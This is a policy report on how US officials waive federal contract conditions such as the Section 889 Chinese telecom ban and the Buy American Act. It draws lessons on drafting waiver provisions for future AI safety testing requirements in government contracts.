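# Waivers of federal contractor restrictions and what they suggest for AI safety conditions

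## What is a waiver of a federal contract condition, and when does it defeat the condition?

A waiver of a federal contract condition is an official's decision to set aside a binding requirement for a named contract, company, agency or class of purchases. Some of the many conditions the United States government attaches to its purchases have little to do with price or quality. For example, Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 keeps certain Chinese telecommunications equipment out of federal contracts, and the Buy American rules favor goods made in the United States. Officials usually have the power to waive such conditions. Anyone who wants to use federal contracts to make AI developers test their systems for safety therefore has to draft a waiver provision as well as a requirement, and the older conditions are the main evidence on how officials use such provisions.

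### From statute to signed contract

The ban on certain foreign-made drones shows how a statute usually becomes a contract condition. Congress passed the American Security Drone Act in 2023 as part of the annual defense authorization act. But contracting officers, the officials with legal authority to sign and change federal contracts, seldom work directly from a statute. They work from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing, which the Department of Defense, the General Services Administration (GSA, the government's central purchasing agency) and NASA issue jointly. On November 12, 2024, these agencies published an interim drone rule requiring contracting officers to put a standard clause into solicitations (requests for bids) and contracts from that day on (Federal Register, 2024). The ban becomes a promise by a particular company only when the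 clause is in a signed contract.

The government has since begun to rewrite the whole FAR. In the new Part 40, published under *FAR Overhaul*, a single clause for all solicitations and contracts combines the drone ban with seven others, including those on TikTok and Kaspersky software. When a bidder discloses that its offer would breach a ban and no exception applies, the contracting officer must decide whether to seek a waiver or award the contract to a bidder that does not need one. An officer who seeks a waiver may not award the contract until receiving written approval. The power to grant a waiver often belongs to someone much more senior. Only the president can waive the required certification about business in Sudan, and an agency that wants relief from a governmentwide order excluding a supplier applies to the official who issued the order.

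Agencies may treat a new waiver as a last resort. In *Workforce guidance on FY2019 NDAA Section 889 "Part B"*, Koses (2020) told GSA's contracting officers to first confirm that the bidder filled in the form correctly, then look for an existing waiver, check whether an exception applies or the equipment falls outside the definition, turn to the next bidder, and rethink the purchase. They were to seek a new waiver only if none of these steps worked and the agency's mission would otherwise fail. When an agency follows such an order, its waiver record covers only the purchases that the earlier steps could not resolve.

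### Six ways out of a requirement

Suppose an agency that maps rivers plans a two-year contract for survey drones at $6 million a year, and the best offer comes from a company selling drones made by a banned manufacturer. The purchase and the details of the rule in the table are invented, but the routes are real.

| Way out | What happens to the river-survey contract | Does it count as a waiver? |
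|---|---|---|
| Waiver | A senior official approves this contract in writing despite the ban | Yes |
| Class waiver | One decision frees all mapping drones, or the whole agency, and the survey contract with them | Yes, but as one waiver, however many contracts it frees |
| Exception | The rule itself leaves out drones for flood protection, and the survey qualifies, so nobody has to grant anything | Normally no |
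| Class deviation | The agency authorizes its staff to leave the drone term out of a group of contracts | No |
| Delayed start | The agency signs the contract a week before the ban takes effect | No |
| Reclassification | The agency describes the machines as tethered camera masts, which the ban does not cover | No |

Under the FAR's Subpart 1.4, a class deviation can omit or reword a clause that the FAR prescribes, for more than one contract action. At most civilian agencies, the agency head or a designee can approve one after consulting the chair of an interagency council, and can skip the consultation if the matter is urgent. The agency sends a copy to the FAR's secretariat, but the subpart itself requires no public notice. An agency may not deviate where a law, executive order or regulation precludes it, so a drone ban that Congress wrote into statute should be safe from this route. A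 condition that rests only on the FAR or on an agency's own policy has much less protection, which matters for any AI term that an agency adopts on its own initiative.

Deviations can also cover the entire FAR. The FAR Council, which oversees the rulebook, began its overhaul in fiscal year 2025 by issuing model class deviations to replace every part until formal rulemaking, according to its 2026 notice in the Federal Register. Guidance from the Department of Commerce (2025) keeps the new text in force for that department's contracting officers until it is rescinded or incorporated into the FAR. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three batches of proposed permanent rules in June 2026, about a year after agencies started using the new text.

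Reclassification is harder to judge because the new label is sometimes correct. A camera on a mast, for example, is not an aircraft. Koses's checklist included a legitimate step of this kind, in which the officer asked whether the banned equipment was a substantial or essential part of any system. Outsiders rarely have the technical facts needed to tell a correct reclassification from an evasion.

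An agency may also do nothing about a breach, which is different from waiving the condition. Barron and Rakoff (2013) write in *In Defense of Big Waiver* that "waiver immunizes; nonenforcement merely looks the other way." If the river agency found banned drones after signing and did nothing, the contractor would still be in breach and a later official could still act. A waiver would make the same conduct lawful while the waiver lasted.

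### Why legislatures grant the power

Nobody can list in advance every case a rule will apply to. Barron and Rakoff cite the law on grain exports, which requires official inspection but lets the Secretary of Agriculture waive it in an emergency, or in other circumstances where a waiver would not impair the law's objectives. The Endangered Species Act has a national security exemption for much the same reason. Congress may not have wanted wildlife protection to override defense, and it could hardly list every situation in which the two would conflict. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), adds the case of a company that can achieve a rule's purpose by other means.

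A lack of suppliers explains many of the waivers in purchasing. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, examined the waivers from domestic-preference laws that agencies had reported on a public website by June 2023. About 86 percent were for products that agencies could not get from American makers in sufficient quantity or quality. That share may be somewhat inflated, because agencies could report this type of waiver since the website's early days.

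Legislators may also include a waiver clause so that they can vote for a strict rule knowing that the executive branch will soften it. Barron and Rakoff concede that Congress can then take credit for a rule that never takes effect and leave the president to face the political consequences of lifting it. They still defend waiver clauses, arguing that Congress would often be unwilling to write a detailed rule without one, and that even a rule officials can lift provides a baseline for judging what they do instead.

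"In Defense of Big Waiver" defends a power to set aside the central requirements of a statute, such as the one the Department of Education used to displace central requirements of the No Child Left Behind Act. It distinguishes this "big waiver" from "little waiver", a limited power to handle exceptional cases. The difference is one of degree and depends on how many parties the power reaches, whether the official must first establish particular facts, and how much of the law the official can lift. Strict wording in a contract condition therefore proves little by itself, because it may be part of a bargain that also includes the waiver clause.

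### What an AI safety condition would require

An AI safety condition is a contract term that makes an AI developer's sales to the government depend on safety testing, a published safety framework or similar practices. A developer might have to test each model before delivery for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and give the agency the results. It might also have to report serious incidents and publish a framework that states which test results would lead it to add safeguards or hold a model back. An agency could waive the testing duty for one model because that duty applies to each product, while the framework duty applies to the whole company, much as one half of Section 889 covers contractors that use the banned equipment even outside their government work. A company-wide duty is harder to defeat by waiver in one respect, because a developer that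 holds three federal contracts and receives a waiver for one must still have the framework under the other two.

### When a waiver defeats the condition

The number of waivers, even if counted accurately, is a poor measure of how much of the government's buying escaped the rules. GAO's total of 745 domestic-preference waivers, from 17 agencies, mixed proposed waivers with final ones, included at least one duplicate, and treated exceptions as waivers. It left out 15 waivers that the Defense Logistics Agency had identified only after awarding the contracts. The website also had no way yet to report purchases in which an agency chose a foreign product because the American one cost too much. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 745.

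Military aid shows more clearly how the share of cases waived can differ from the share of money waived. The Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008 bars several kinds of military assistance to governments that recruit or use child soldiers, unless the president issues a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2017), citing the Stimson Center, a policy institute, reported that presidents had granted waivers in nearly 60 percent of cases, and that those waivers let through 95 percent of the assistance the law would otherwise have stopped. The Stimson Center (2026) still compares waived with prohibited dollars, and describes its results as approximations because the public data are incomplete.

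Duration matters as well as value, and a measure called waiver exposure combines them. It is the share of covered spending or use that runs under waivers:

**Waiver exposure = (waived value × duration) ÷ (covered value × duration)**

The top line adds up all the waivers, and the bottom line adds up all the contracts to which the condition applies.

Suppose the river agency has five drone contracts, each lasting two years. The survey contract costs $6 million a year and the other four cost $1 million a year each, so covered spending is 10 × 2, or $20 million. If the survey contract runs under a waiver for both years, the waived part is 6 × 2, or $12 million, and exposure is 60 percent. If the waiver ends after six months because the contractor has replaced its drones, the waived part is 6 × 0.5, or $3 million, and exposure is 15 percent. If one of the small contracts needed that six-month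 waiver instead, exposure would be 0.5 ÷ 20, or 2.5 percent. A count of waivers would give the same result in all three cases, one contract in five.

Value here must mean spending per year, because total spending would count a contract's length twice. Duration should be how long the non-compliance lasts, which can be much longer than the waiver is valid. For example, a waiver that covers a single day's purchase can allow an agency to fly banned drones for years. For AI, dollars may be the wrong unit, since a cheap license can cover a whole department. The number of users, or of tasks the system performs, might be a better weight.

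Exposure also weights every dollar equally, so it is necessary to check which purchases the waivers cover. Exposure of 5 percent would be alarming if the waivers covered the drones that photograph dams and military bases. GSA's Section 889 guidance discouraged such waivers. Koses wrote that the agency did not expect to grant waivers for contractors involved in developing sensitive technology.

Whether a waiver defeats the condition also depends on what terms come with it. A company seeking a Section 889 waiver from GSA normally had to supply an inventory of its banned equipment and a dated plan for ending its non-compliance. Under the new Part 40, an agency that seeks relief from an exclusion order must describe any other measures it will take against the risk. A waiver may reduce safety only slightly if someone enforces terms like these, but if the agency asks for nothing, the waiver removes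 the condition for that contract.

Outsiders can't judge any of this unless they can see the waivers. ACUS recommends that agencies announce how long each waiver lasts and, where practicable, publish written reasons. GSA planned to list its approved Section 889 waivers on a page that only its own employees could open, although it also had to notify Congress within 30 days of each approval. Besides limiting oversight, secrecy can keep an agency from learning about a product that complies. The 15 Defense Logistics Agency waivers missing from GAO's count had also skipped the public comment period, which exists partly so that manufacturers can come forward with such products.

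No single level of exposure shows that a condition has failed. High exposure defeats a condition on any reasonable reading if it lasts for years, covers the riskiest purchases and brings no substitute safeguards, though ACUS notes that frequent waivers can also be a sign of an outdated or ineffective rule. Low exposure is harder to interpret, because exceptions, deviations and reclassification remove purchases from both the numerator and the denominator. It is reassuring only when the condition still covers roughly the purchases its drafters had in mind. For example, if the river agency relabels its survey drones as camera masts, covered spending falls from $20 million to $8 million and exposure drops to zero, but the agency still has the banned equipment.

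## Who received waivers from the Section 889 ban, and did the ban still hold?

Section 889 is the existing contract condition that most resembles a company-wide AI safety condition. Congress passed it in 2018 to keep equipment from five Chinese companies away from federal agencies and their suppliers. The five are Huawei and ZTE, which make telephone and network equipment; Hytera, which makes two-way radios; and Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras.

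### What the ban covers

Part A has barred agencies from buying the covered equipment and services since August 13, 2019 (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2020). Part B, which took effect a year later, bars agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with a company that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even if the company never uses it for government work. *Expired* (2022), a note to clients from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the example of a contractor whose office in Thailand runs on Huawei equipment. No agency can contract with that company, whatever its American offices use.

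In the new FAR text, which the Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026) reproduces, the ban covers all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but products from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua only for certain purposes, such as public safety, the security of government buildings and the surveillance of critical infrastructure. The same rules apply to their subsidiaries and affiliates, and the Secretary of Defense can add other companies with ties to the Chinese government.

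The security argument is mainly about remote access. According to GAO's *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026), an intruder can enter a network through a connected camera or router and then spread malware to other systems. The audit cites an August 2024 warning from the government's cybersecurity agency that hackers had exploited critical flaws in cameras made by a company with links to China. It also mentions Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking group that has broken into American telecommunications, energy and water systems since at least 2021. Those break-ins are less direct evidence for the ban than the camera warning, because the audit does not tie them to the banned brands.

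### Two ways to get a waiver

Congress gave agency heads a temporary power to waive the ban and gave the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence agencies, a lasting one. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.2104 Waivers* (2026) describes both powers.

| | Agency head | DNI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | A compelling justification for more time to comply | The waiver is in the national security interests of the United States |
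| Number of waivers | One for each government office that asks | No limit |
| Documents | A full account of the banned equipment in the supply chain, and a phase-out plan | The rule asks for none |
| Advance notice, for Part B | Consultation with the DNI's office, then 15 days' notice to it and to an interagency security council | The rule asks for none |
| Notice to Congress | Within 30 days of approval | The rule asks for none |
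| Latest end date | August 13, 2021 for Part A; August 13, 2022 for Part B | None |

The agency-head power was in effect a transition period with paperwork requirements. For a Part B waiver, the agency also had to attest to Congress that, to its knowledge, the waiver would not materially increase the risk to national security. In an emergency such as a major disaster, the agency head could skip the consultation but had to notify the DNI's office and the council within 30 days of awarding the contract.

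Published accounts disagree about when agency heads' power to grant waivers ended. GAO gives August 13, 2021, and Mayer Brown gives August 13, 2022. Judge Silfen (2025), in *The QED Group LLC v. The United States*, a case about a DNI waiver, gives September 2022. Most of the difference arises because the regulation gave each half of the ban its own two-year period, counted from the day that half took effect, so GAO's date is right for Part A and Mayer Brown's for Part B. The September date looks like a mistake, possibly because a large defense waiver ended that month. Silfen also describes the DNI's power as beginning after the first two years, but the DNI was already granting waivers in August 2020.

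### The Defense Department's waiver

The Department of Defense received the broadest of the known waivers. On August 12, 2020, the day before Part B took effect, DNI John Ratcliffe exempted many of its purchases until September 30. The exempted purchases included food, clothing, maintenance services and non-electronic construction materials, according to the Security Industry Association's *New Compliance Deadline for Sec. 889 (a)(1)(B)* (2020). Mayer Brown notes that the waiver identified purchases by product service code, the government's label for a category of goods or services, so it was a class waiver.

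Defense officials presented the waiver as a short delay. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told reporters that it would prevent interruptions to purchasing at the end of the fiscal year and should not become a general slowdown, as Nextgov reported in *Pentagon Acquisition Chief Hints Section 889 Supply Chain Waiver May Be Extended* (2020). In August she said that the department would not seek further waivers at that time, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Extends Deadline for Contractors' Ban on Chinese Equipment* (2020). On September 29, Ratcliffe extended the seven-week waiver by two years. His new memorandum changed only the end date, according to *DOD Extends Section 889 Waiver to September 30, 2022* (2020), a note by the law firm PilieroMazza.

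Although the law does not require a phase-out plan for a DNI waiver, Ratcliffe asked for something close to one. Before considering an extension, he wanted evidence that the department understood the added risks and had taken measures against them. The law firm Venable (2020) reported that he also wanted a "committed plan" to look for alternatives to contractors that used the equipment. Mayer Brown says that he based the extension on information from the department, so the department presumably gave him some answer. But if PilieroMazza is right that only the date changed, any plan the department offered did not become a term of the extended waiver.

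The waiver left the most sensitive purchases under the ban. A department spokeswoman told Inside Defense that it was limited to "low-risk, high-volume items" and did not apply to major weapon systems or any activity supporting them. This limit was sensible but imperfect, because "low-risk" describes what the department buys, while Part B concerns what the supplier uses. PilieroMazza's examples of low-risk purchases include transportation and medical care. Companies in both fields may keep records, such as movement schedules or patient files, that a foreign intelligence service would want.

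Industry groups complained that the waiver was too narrow. The National Defense Industrial Association, a nonprofit that represents defense companies, told Inside Defense that most of its members, including many small businesses, still had to comply with a "very problematic interim rule" during the pandemic. It wanted the government to suspend the rule until the end of fiscal year 2021. The Acquisition Reform Working Group, a coalition of industry associations, asked Congress for a suspension so that companies would have more time to identify and replace the equipment.

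The burden was real, since a company can't answer the Part B question without examining its whole business. But neither group estimated the cost in the statements Inside Defense reported. The suspension they wanted would also have exempted the makers of weapon systems, which the waiver had deliberately left out.

The defense waiver, the broadest known, grew to sixteen times its original length after officials had called it temporary, but it ended on its new date, September 30, 2022. Agency heads had lost their power to grant waivers seven weeks earlier, so the department could get another only by persuading the DNI again. Government lawyers told Silfen in 2025 that the waiver had expired, and they named no successor. It is not public whether suppliers spent the two years replacing their equipment.

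### Waivers for work abroad

Aid organizations and federal agents overseas often could not avoid covered equipment, however much they spent. In some countries every telephone network contains it, and a visiting contractor cannot replace it. USAID, then the main US foreign aid agency, announced in 2020 that the DNI had granted it a waiver for contracts that advanced its foreign assistance mission overseas. According to Silfen's opinion, the waiver's end date was 2022.

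In 2021, USAID announced a modified waiver that would run through 2028. It covers contractors and grant recipients only when they cannot avoid the banned technology because no compliant provider operates in the country, as in Egypt. The new waiver is much narrower than the old one and lasts much longer, which makes sense if the obstacle is a foreign telephone network. A phase-out plan from a contractor would achieve little, because only the Egyptian operators can replace their equipment. How much aid spending relies on the waiver depends on how many countries have no compliant provider, and the opinion does not give that number.

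The Department of Justice has waivers for a similar reason. Its officials told GAO that the DNI's office granted them so the department could buy covered devices for countries where nothing else works with the local networks. A memorandum between the department and the DNI's office sets out risk controls for the phones. The department forbids agents to connect the devices to its networks and tells them to avoid discussing sensitive operations on them. The second rule is weaker than a technical block because it depends on each agent's discipline. Although GAO could not publish the number of devices, these are the best-documented safeguards attached to any known Section 889 waiver.

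The State Department may also have a waiver. According to Silfen, the government said that the DNI had granted only USAID's waiver, the expired defense waiver and "possibly" one for State. That list omitted the Justice Department's own waivers, although a Justice Department lawyer was representing the government. The DNI may have granted them after the January 2025 hearing, or the lawyers may have listed only waivers of Part B, whereas the Justice Department needed permission to buy equipment, which Part A covers. The lawyers may also not have known about them. Whatever the reason, the government could not give a federal judge a definite list of the waivers, though there appear to be only a handful.

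### QED Group v. United States

The QED case was about whether a waiver received through one agency protects a company at another. QED Group, which does business as Q2 Impact, won a USAID contract in Egypt in 2022 and relied on the waiver that runs to 2028. It then bid for a place on OASIS+, a GSA program that approves companies to compete for professional services orders from across the government.

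Q2 Impact claimed 38 of 50 possible credits, and bidders in its category needed 36. The company promised not to provide covered equipment under the new contract, but disclosed that it used such equipment. When GSA asked about this, the company explained that it used the equipment only in Egypt, where it had to connect to the local network. GSA disqualified Q2 Impact without checking its credits because the agency believed it could not contract with any company that reported using the equipment.

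GAO, which audits agencies and also decides bid disputes, sided with GSA in November 2024. It reasoned that GSA would need a new waiver and had no duty to seek one. Q2 Impact then sued in the Court of Federal Claims. Judge Silfen ruled for the company after a hearing in January 2025 and published a written opinion on March 14.

Several official statements supported the government's position. The FAR Council rejected a uniform waiver process in 2020 and wrote that one agency's waiver would not necessarily show whether another agency should grant one. USAID told contractors in its own guidance that they would need a separate waiver for each agency. Under the Part B contract clause, the ban applies whether or not a company uses the equipment for federal work.

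Silfen found that the FAR Council's statements were almost all about waivers from agency heads, who have different missions and tolerances for risk. The law's provision on DNI waivers is a single sentence that does not address the question. GSA had not published a considered interpretation of it, and courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. In the contract clause, the same paragraph makes an exception for equipment covered by a waiver.

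She concluded that the DNI's waiver covered the company's use of the equipment on its Egyptian contract, and that this use could not disqualify the company elsewhere. Otherwise the DNI would have to issue a second waiver for the same equipment on the same contract, which she considered oddly redundant.

The ruling still limits where a company can use the equipment. Q2 Impact would need a new waiver to use it on GSA work or in its private business. Agencies can also state in a request for bids that they will not accept companies that use covered equipment, even under a waiver. The government had warned that a compromised device might infect a server that the contractor also uses for more sensitive work. Silfen found this concern understandable but left it to each agency to write such a restriction. An agency now has to add that restriction to keep such a company out, whereas under GSA's reading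 it had to obtain a waiver to let the company in.

GSA then evaluated the bid and gave the company its place before the end of March, according to Washington Technology's *Q2 Impact wins legal fight to secure OASIS+ seat* (2025). The parties ended the case in April because nothing remained in dispute, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Federal Contractor Drops Solicitation Exclusion Claims as 'Moot'* (2025). No appeals court reviewed the interpretation, so another judge could read the law differently.

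A waiver of a company-wide rule can matter well beyond the contract that prompted it. Part B normally disqualifies a company at every agency for a single use of the banned equipment, so a waiver prompted by one small aid contract can let the company compete for orders across the federal government again.

### What GAO found on agencies' networks

GAO's May 2026 audit is the best public evidence on whether the banned equipment stayed out of the government. It covered six departments that have intelligence units. GAO asked them about all their searches for the equipment from 2019 to August 2025, then had each run a new search on a single day between September and December 2025.

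| Department | How it searched | Found on its network in recent searches | Known equipment off its network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Equipment inventories, network scans, physical inspection | Three devices | More than 1,000 cameras and recorders in 2019; present number unknown |
| Energy | Equipment inventories, network scans | One possible device | None reported |
| Homeland Security | Equipment inventories, network scans, purchase records | None | None reported |
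| Justice | Equipment inventories, network scans, purchase records | None | Devices for use abroad, including phones; number not public |
| State | Equipment inventories, network scans | None | None reported |
| Treasury | Equipment inventories, network scans, purchase records | None | Analog cameras at one facility |

The Defense Department had blocked outside access to its three devices and was working to remove them. Energy officials thought their scan might have misidentified the one device it flagged, and were still checking. The Treasury was buying replacements for its cameras. Homeland Security found no banned equipment on its network, but it found and removed software from the banned companies.

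These numbers are small for departments of this size, but each search method can miss equipment. Network scans do not detect devices that are off the network, and may not cover classified networks or phones that connect only occasionally. Most of the departments said their scans reached between 76 and 100 percent of their network equipment. The Defense Department's December scan covered only the perimeter of its network. Purchase records include equipment that never connects to a network, but may not show where it is now. Physical inspections do show where equipment is, but they are slow and expensive, and only the Defense Department documented one.

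The larger gap is that GAO asked the departments to search for the five companies but not their subsidiaries and affiliates, because no authoritative public list of those exists. A 2019 Defense Department inventory of video surveillance equipment found more than 300 devices from the five companies connected to the department's network. The total rose to about 1,500 when the department added subsidiaries, affiliates and manufacturers that had disclosed covered products. A search for only the five names could therefore have missed roughly four-fifths of the devices. The share may differ for routers, or for cameras in 2025, but it makes the finding of three devices less reassuring.

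The department was also slow to act on the equipment it found in its 2019 inventory. It judged that more than 40 percent of the 300 or so connected devices posed a high risk, because they were in secure spaces. Officials met from March to May 2021 to plan a response, could not agree on one, and took no further action at that time. As of August 2025, they did not know whether the 1,000 or more devices off the network were still in use. One official thought most were probably gone, because outdoor cameras last about five years and the ban prevents the department from renewing contracts to repair them. The inventory covered only 17 of the department's 46 components, although the department estimated that those 17 controlled over 75 percent of the relevant spaces.

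Section 889 restricts buying but lets agencies keep using what they already own, so the department needed no waiver for any of this equipment it had bought before the ban. For the cameras in secure rooms, this exception may have mattered more than any waiver, because it requires no phase-out plan, sets no end date and involves no decision that anyone has to report. Waiver exposure does not include equipment kept under this exception.

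Sellers can also hide a product's origin by "white-labeling" it, which means putting their own brand on another manufacturer's product. The Treasury learned that its equipment included banned cameras through an investigation of Aventura Technologies, an American company that sold Chinese surveillance equipment as its own. Prosecutors charged Aventura in 2019, and it pleaded guilty in March 2024. Some manufacturers are also reluctant to tell agencies who makes their components, which Homeland Security officials described as an obstacle to checking equipment the department already has.

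### Contractors certify themselves

GAO examined the government's own equipment, so its audit is evidence about Part A. The audit can't show how many contractors use banned equipment in breach of Part B, because GAO did not search their offices.

The government depends on contractors' own reports to know whether they comply. A bidder must make a "reasonable inquiry" before stating whether it uses covered equipment. This means checking information it already has, and requires no internal or outside audit. A contractor that discovers such equipment during a contract must report it within one business day. Mayer Brown warns that an inaccurate statement can lead to contract termination and fraud claims. For Part A, bidders do not currently have to make any inquiry before stating that they will not supply the equipment, according to *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026), a post on the law firm Covington's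 blog, Inside Government Contracts.

Self-certification depends on companies knowing what equipment they use, and GAO found that even departments with network scanners struggle to identify rebranded products. A small contractor that checks its purchase files could honestly report that it uses nothing covered while using a rebranded camera. Companies also have little incentive to investigate. Q2 Impact investigated and disclosed what it found, and GSA disqualified it. A competitor in Egypt that had not asked what the local network contained would have passed. The threat of a fraud claim discourages deliberate lies but does much less to make companies check thoroughly.

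Proposed rules would change both the inquiry and the ban. In June 2026, the FAR Council's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul* (2026) proposed one reasonable-inquiry standard for all the security bans, which would still not require audits. Contractors would have 72 hours to report a discovery. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026) explains that submitting an offer would count as a statement of compliance unless the bidder disclosed a problem. This would save paperwork, but a company would no longer have to answer a direct question about its equipment and might give the matter less thought.

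The proposal would also narrow what counts as "use" under Part B. Commercial sales, maintenance, testing services, warranty services and employees' personal equipment would not individually count. The FAR Council describes this as a clarification, made in response to comments about the burden of the earlier rules, and few people would want a company to lose its contracts because an employee owns a Huawei phone. But some companies that might have needed a waiver under a strict reading of those rules would no longer need one.

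Another change would instead widen the ban to cover equipment that a banned company designed or developed, or whose intellectual property it licensed, as well as equipment it manufactured. Some rebranded products would then be easier to classify, if someone discovers where they came from.

The ban also has a gap for subcontractors. Wiley notes that prime contractors would have to pass the ban on supplying the equipment down to their subcontractors, but not the Part B ban on using it. A subcontractor could therefore use Huawei equipment in its own offices without a waiver.

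### How much business ran under waivers

Neither the GAO audit nor the QED opinion gives a total number of Section 889 waivers, and the FAR does not require anyone to publish one. Congress should have received a notice for every agency-head waiver, so someone with access to those notices could count those waivers, but the regulation does not require notice to Congress for DNI waivers. The public record shows that the Departments of Defense and Justice, USAID, and possibly the State Department received waivers. It does not show how many agency heads granted waivers before August 2022.

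The ban seems to have held fairly well despite the known DNI waivers. The broadest waiver excluded weapons and has ended, USAID's became narrower when it was renewed, and the Justice Department's has safeguards. But this assessment is based only on the waivers' scope, because the amount spent under them is unknown.

Suppose, for a rough upper limit, that the low-risk categories covered by the defense waiver made up 20 percent of the department's contract spending, and that every supplier in them used banned equipment. Exposure would then have been 20 percent while the waiver lasted. The waiver was in force for about a third of the time between August 2020, when Part B took effect, and December 2026, so exposure over the whole period would have averaged about 7 percent. The real figure would be lower, since many suppliers of food and clothing presumably had no such equipment.

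The government could replace the assumption with real numbers. The FAR Council already uses product service codes to count contractors in its published analyses, so anyone with the list of waived codes could add up the spending. Finding out which suppliers relied on the waiver would be harder. Some of that information may exist, because the Army's purchasing rules, which Silfen cites, gave staff special codes for paying merchants that reported using banned equipment but were covered by a DNI waiver.

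## How often are Buy American rules waived, and how much escapes without a waiver?

There is much better public data on the Buy American Act of 1933 than on Section 889, because agencies must record where the products they buy come from and which rule allowed each foreign purchase. In the latest year with a published breakdown, less than a tenth of agencies' spending on foreign products was allowed under the ordinary grounds for setting the Act aside. The rest went to goods for use abroad and goods from allies and trading partners that the government had already exempted as a group.

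### What counts as American

The Act applies to goods for use inside the United States, but not to services or very small purchases. A manufactured product normally counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and American components make up enough of its total component cost. GAO's *Buy American Act* (2018) put the required share at more than 50 percent, and GAO's 2023 report on waivers put it at 60 percent. A 2022 amendment to the FAR scheduled a further rise, to 65 percent for products delivered from 2024 through 2028 and 75 percent after that.

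When the threshold rises, some products that used to qualify as domestic count as foreign, and an agency that still wants them needs a legal ground to buy them. Waivers could therefore increase because the rule has become stricter, even if officials are no more lenient than before.

Most off-the-shelf commercial products don't have to meet the component test. A computer assembled in Texas entirely from Asian parts can count as American, so the agency buying it needs no waiver and the purchase isn't recorded as foreign.

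Bidders certify the origin of their own products, as they do under Section 889. They can certify once a year for broad categories of goods or separately in each offer. Calculating origin can be difficult for a company that buys parts from many suppliers. In June 2026, GSA asked contractors what they know about this calculation (Bennet 2026, *GSA Releases RFI on New Approaches to Buy American Act Compliance, Representation*).

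### The grounds for buying foreign

The most common reason given in posted waivers is nonavailability, meaning American producers do not make the item in sufficient quantity or satisfactory quality. The FAR lists classes of goods, such as coffee and bauxite, that the government has already found unavailable, although an agency must still look for American sources before buying them abroad. For other goods, a senior contracting official normally decides in writing whether they are unavailable. In 2018 the official could skip the written decision if the agency had advertised an open competition and no one had offered an American product.

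An agency head can also find that applying the preference would be against the public interest. Urgent need mainly changes the procedure. An agency that has to limit competition in an unforeseen emergency can skip the public comment period but must report the waiver within 30 days of awarding the contract.

Unreasonable cost is largely a matter of arithmetic. If the lowest bid is foreign, the contracting officer adds a percentage to it and compares the result with the lowest American bid. The markup is only for the comparison, and the agency pays the winner's actual price. Suppose the foreign bid is $100,000 and the lowest American bid is $125,000:

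| Buyer and lowest American bidder | Markup | Foreign bid as compared | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency, large company | 20% | $120,000 | Foreign |
| Civilian agency, small business | 30% | $130,000 | American |
| Department of Defense | 50% | $150,000 | American |

In 2018 the civilian markups were only 6 and 12 percent, so the foreign bidder would have won at a civilian agency with either markup. The higher markups should have reduced purchases on this ground. Nobody outside the government can easily check whether they did, because agencies cannot post these waivers on the public website.

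### Where the foreign purchases came from

GAO's 2018 study used the federal contract database to measure purchases of foreign products. Agencies committed $508 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2017, of which about $196 billion was for products that the Act might cover. They recorded about $7.8 billion of that, or 4 percent, as spending on foreign products. The share ranged from about 3 to 8 percent in the previous four years.

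The database also records the ground for each foreign purchase:

| Ground | Defense | Civilian | Total | Separate decision to set the Act aside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use outside the United States | $3.3 billion | $393 million | $3.7 billion | No, because the Act does not apply |
| Defense agreements with allies | $2.88 billion | $10 million | $2.9 billion | No, because one standing decision covers each country |
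| Nonavailability, unreasonable cost and the other governmentwide exceptions | $226 million | $482 million | $700 million | Sometimes |
| Trade agreements | $41 million | $514 million | $550 million | No, because the waiver covers all eligible products |

Only the third row contains waivers for individual purchases, and it makes up about 0.4 percent of the $196 billion. The share waived this way is probably smaller, because the row also includes commercial information technology and goods for resale in military grocery stores, neither of which needs a waiver decision. Counting the standing waivers for allies and trading partners raises the share to about 2 percent. By either count, the preference held on paper for nearly all the spending.

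Not all purchases in the largest row, for use outside the United States, were free of restrictions, because the Department of Defense applies a similar preference of its own to many goods that it uses abroad, though not to fuel. The label can also be broader than it sounds. The Department of Health and Human Services applied it to a $44.7 million purchase of Ebola vaccines from the Netherlands because it stored them mainly overseas. That contract made up about a ninth of the row's civilian total.

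GAO also found six wrong entries when it compared the database with the files for 38 contracts at four departments. Three listed the wrong ground, and three misstated whether the product was American. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, had recorded $18 million of Italian aircraft parts as made in the United States. GAO chose the 38 contracts to include a mix of cases, so the error rate of about one in six cannot be generalized to the whole government.

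Some errors are visible in the totals. Civilian agencies cannot use the Defense Department's agreements with allies, yet they recorded $10 million under them. More than 5 percent of the spending recorded under trade agreements was for contracts reserved for small businesses, to which those agreements do not apply. The database also lacked a way to mark purchases too small for the Act to cover, so staff had to pick an exception they did not need. These errors affect the split between grounds more than the foreign total. A mistake like the one with the Italian parts is more serious because it removes a purchase from that total. GAO warned that the true total could be higher than $7.8 billion.

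The 2017 figures appear to be the latest public breakdown by ground, and they describe a period when the content test was looser and the civilian price markups were much smaller. GAO recommended in 2018 that OMB improve the data, and still listed the recommendation as open in its last update, from September 2023.

### Allies, trade partners and computers

The defense agreements rest on the Defense Department's decision that restricting products from 27 partner countries, including Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, would be against the public interest. In effect, the department issued a class waiver for each country, so a contracting officer who buys British aircraft parts needs no approval from a superior, whatever the price.

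This arrangement is also meant to help the department's equipment work with that of its allies, and the partner countries open their own defense purchasing in return. But the same purchase can leave very different records at two agencies. When the Department of Veterans Affairs spent $71,000 on Canadian medical imaging equipment, it had to consider whether a trade agreement applied and then relied on nonavailability, which can require further review. The Defense Department could have bought similar equipment under its agreement with Canada.

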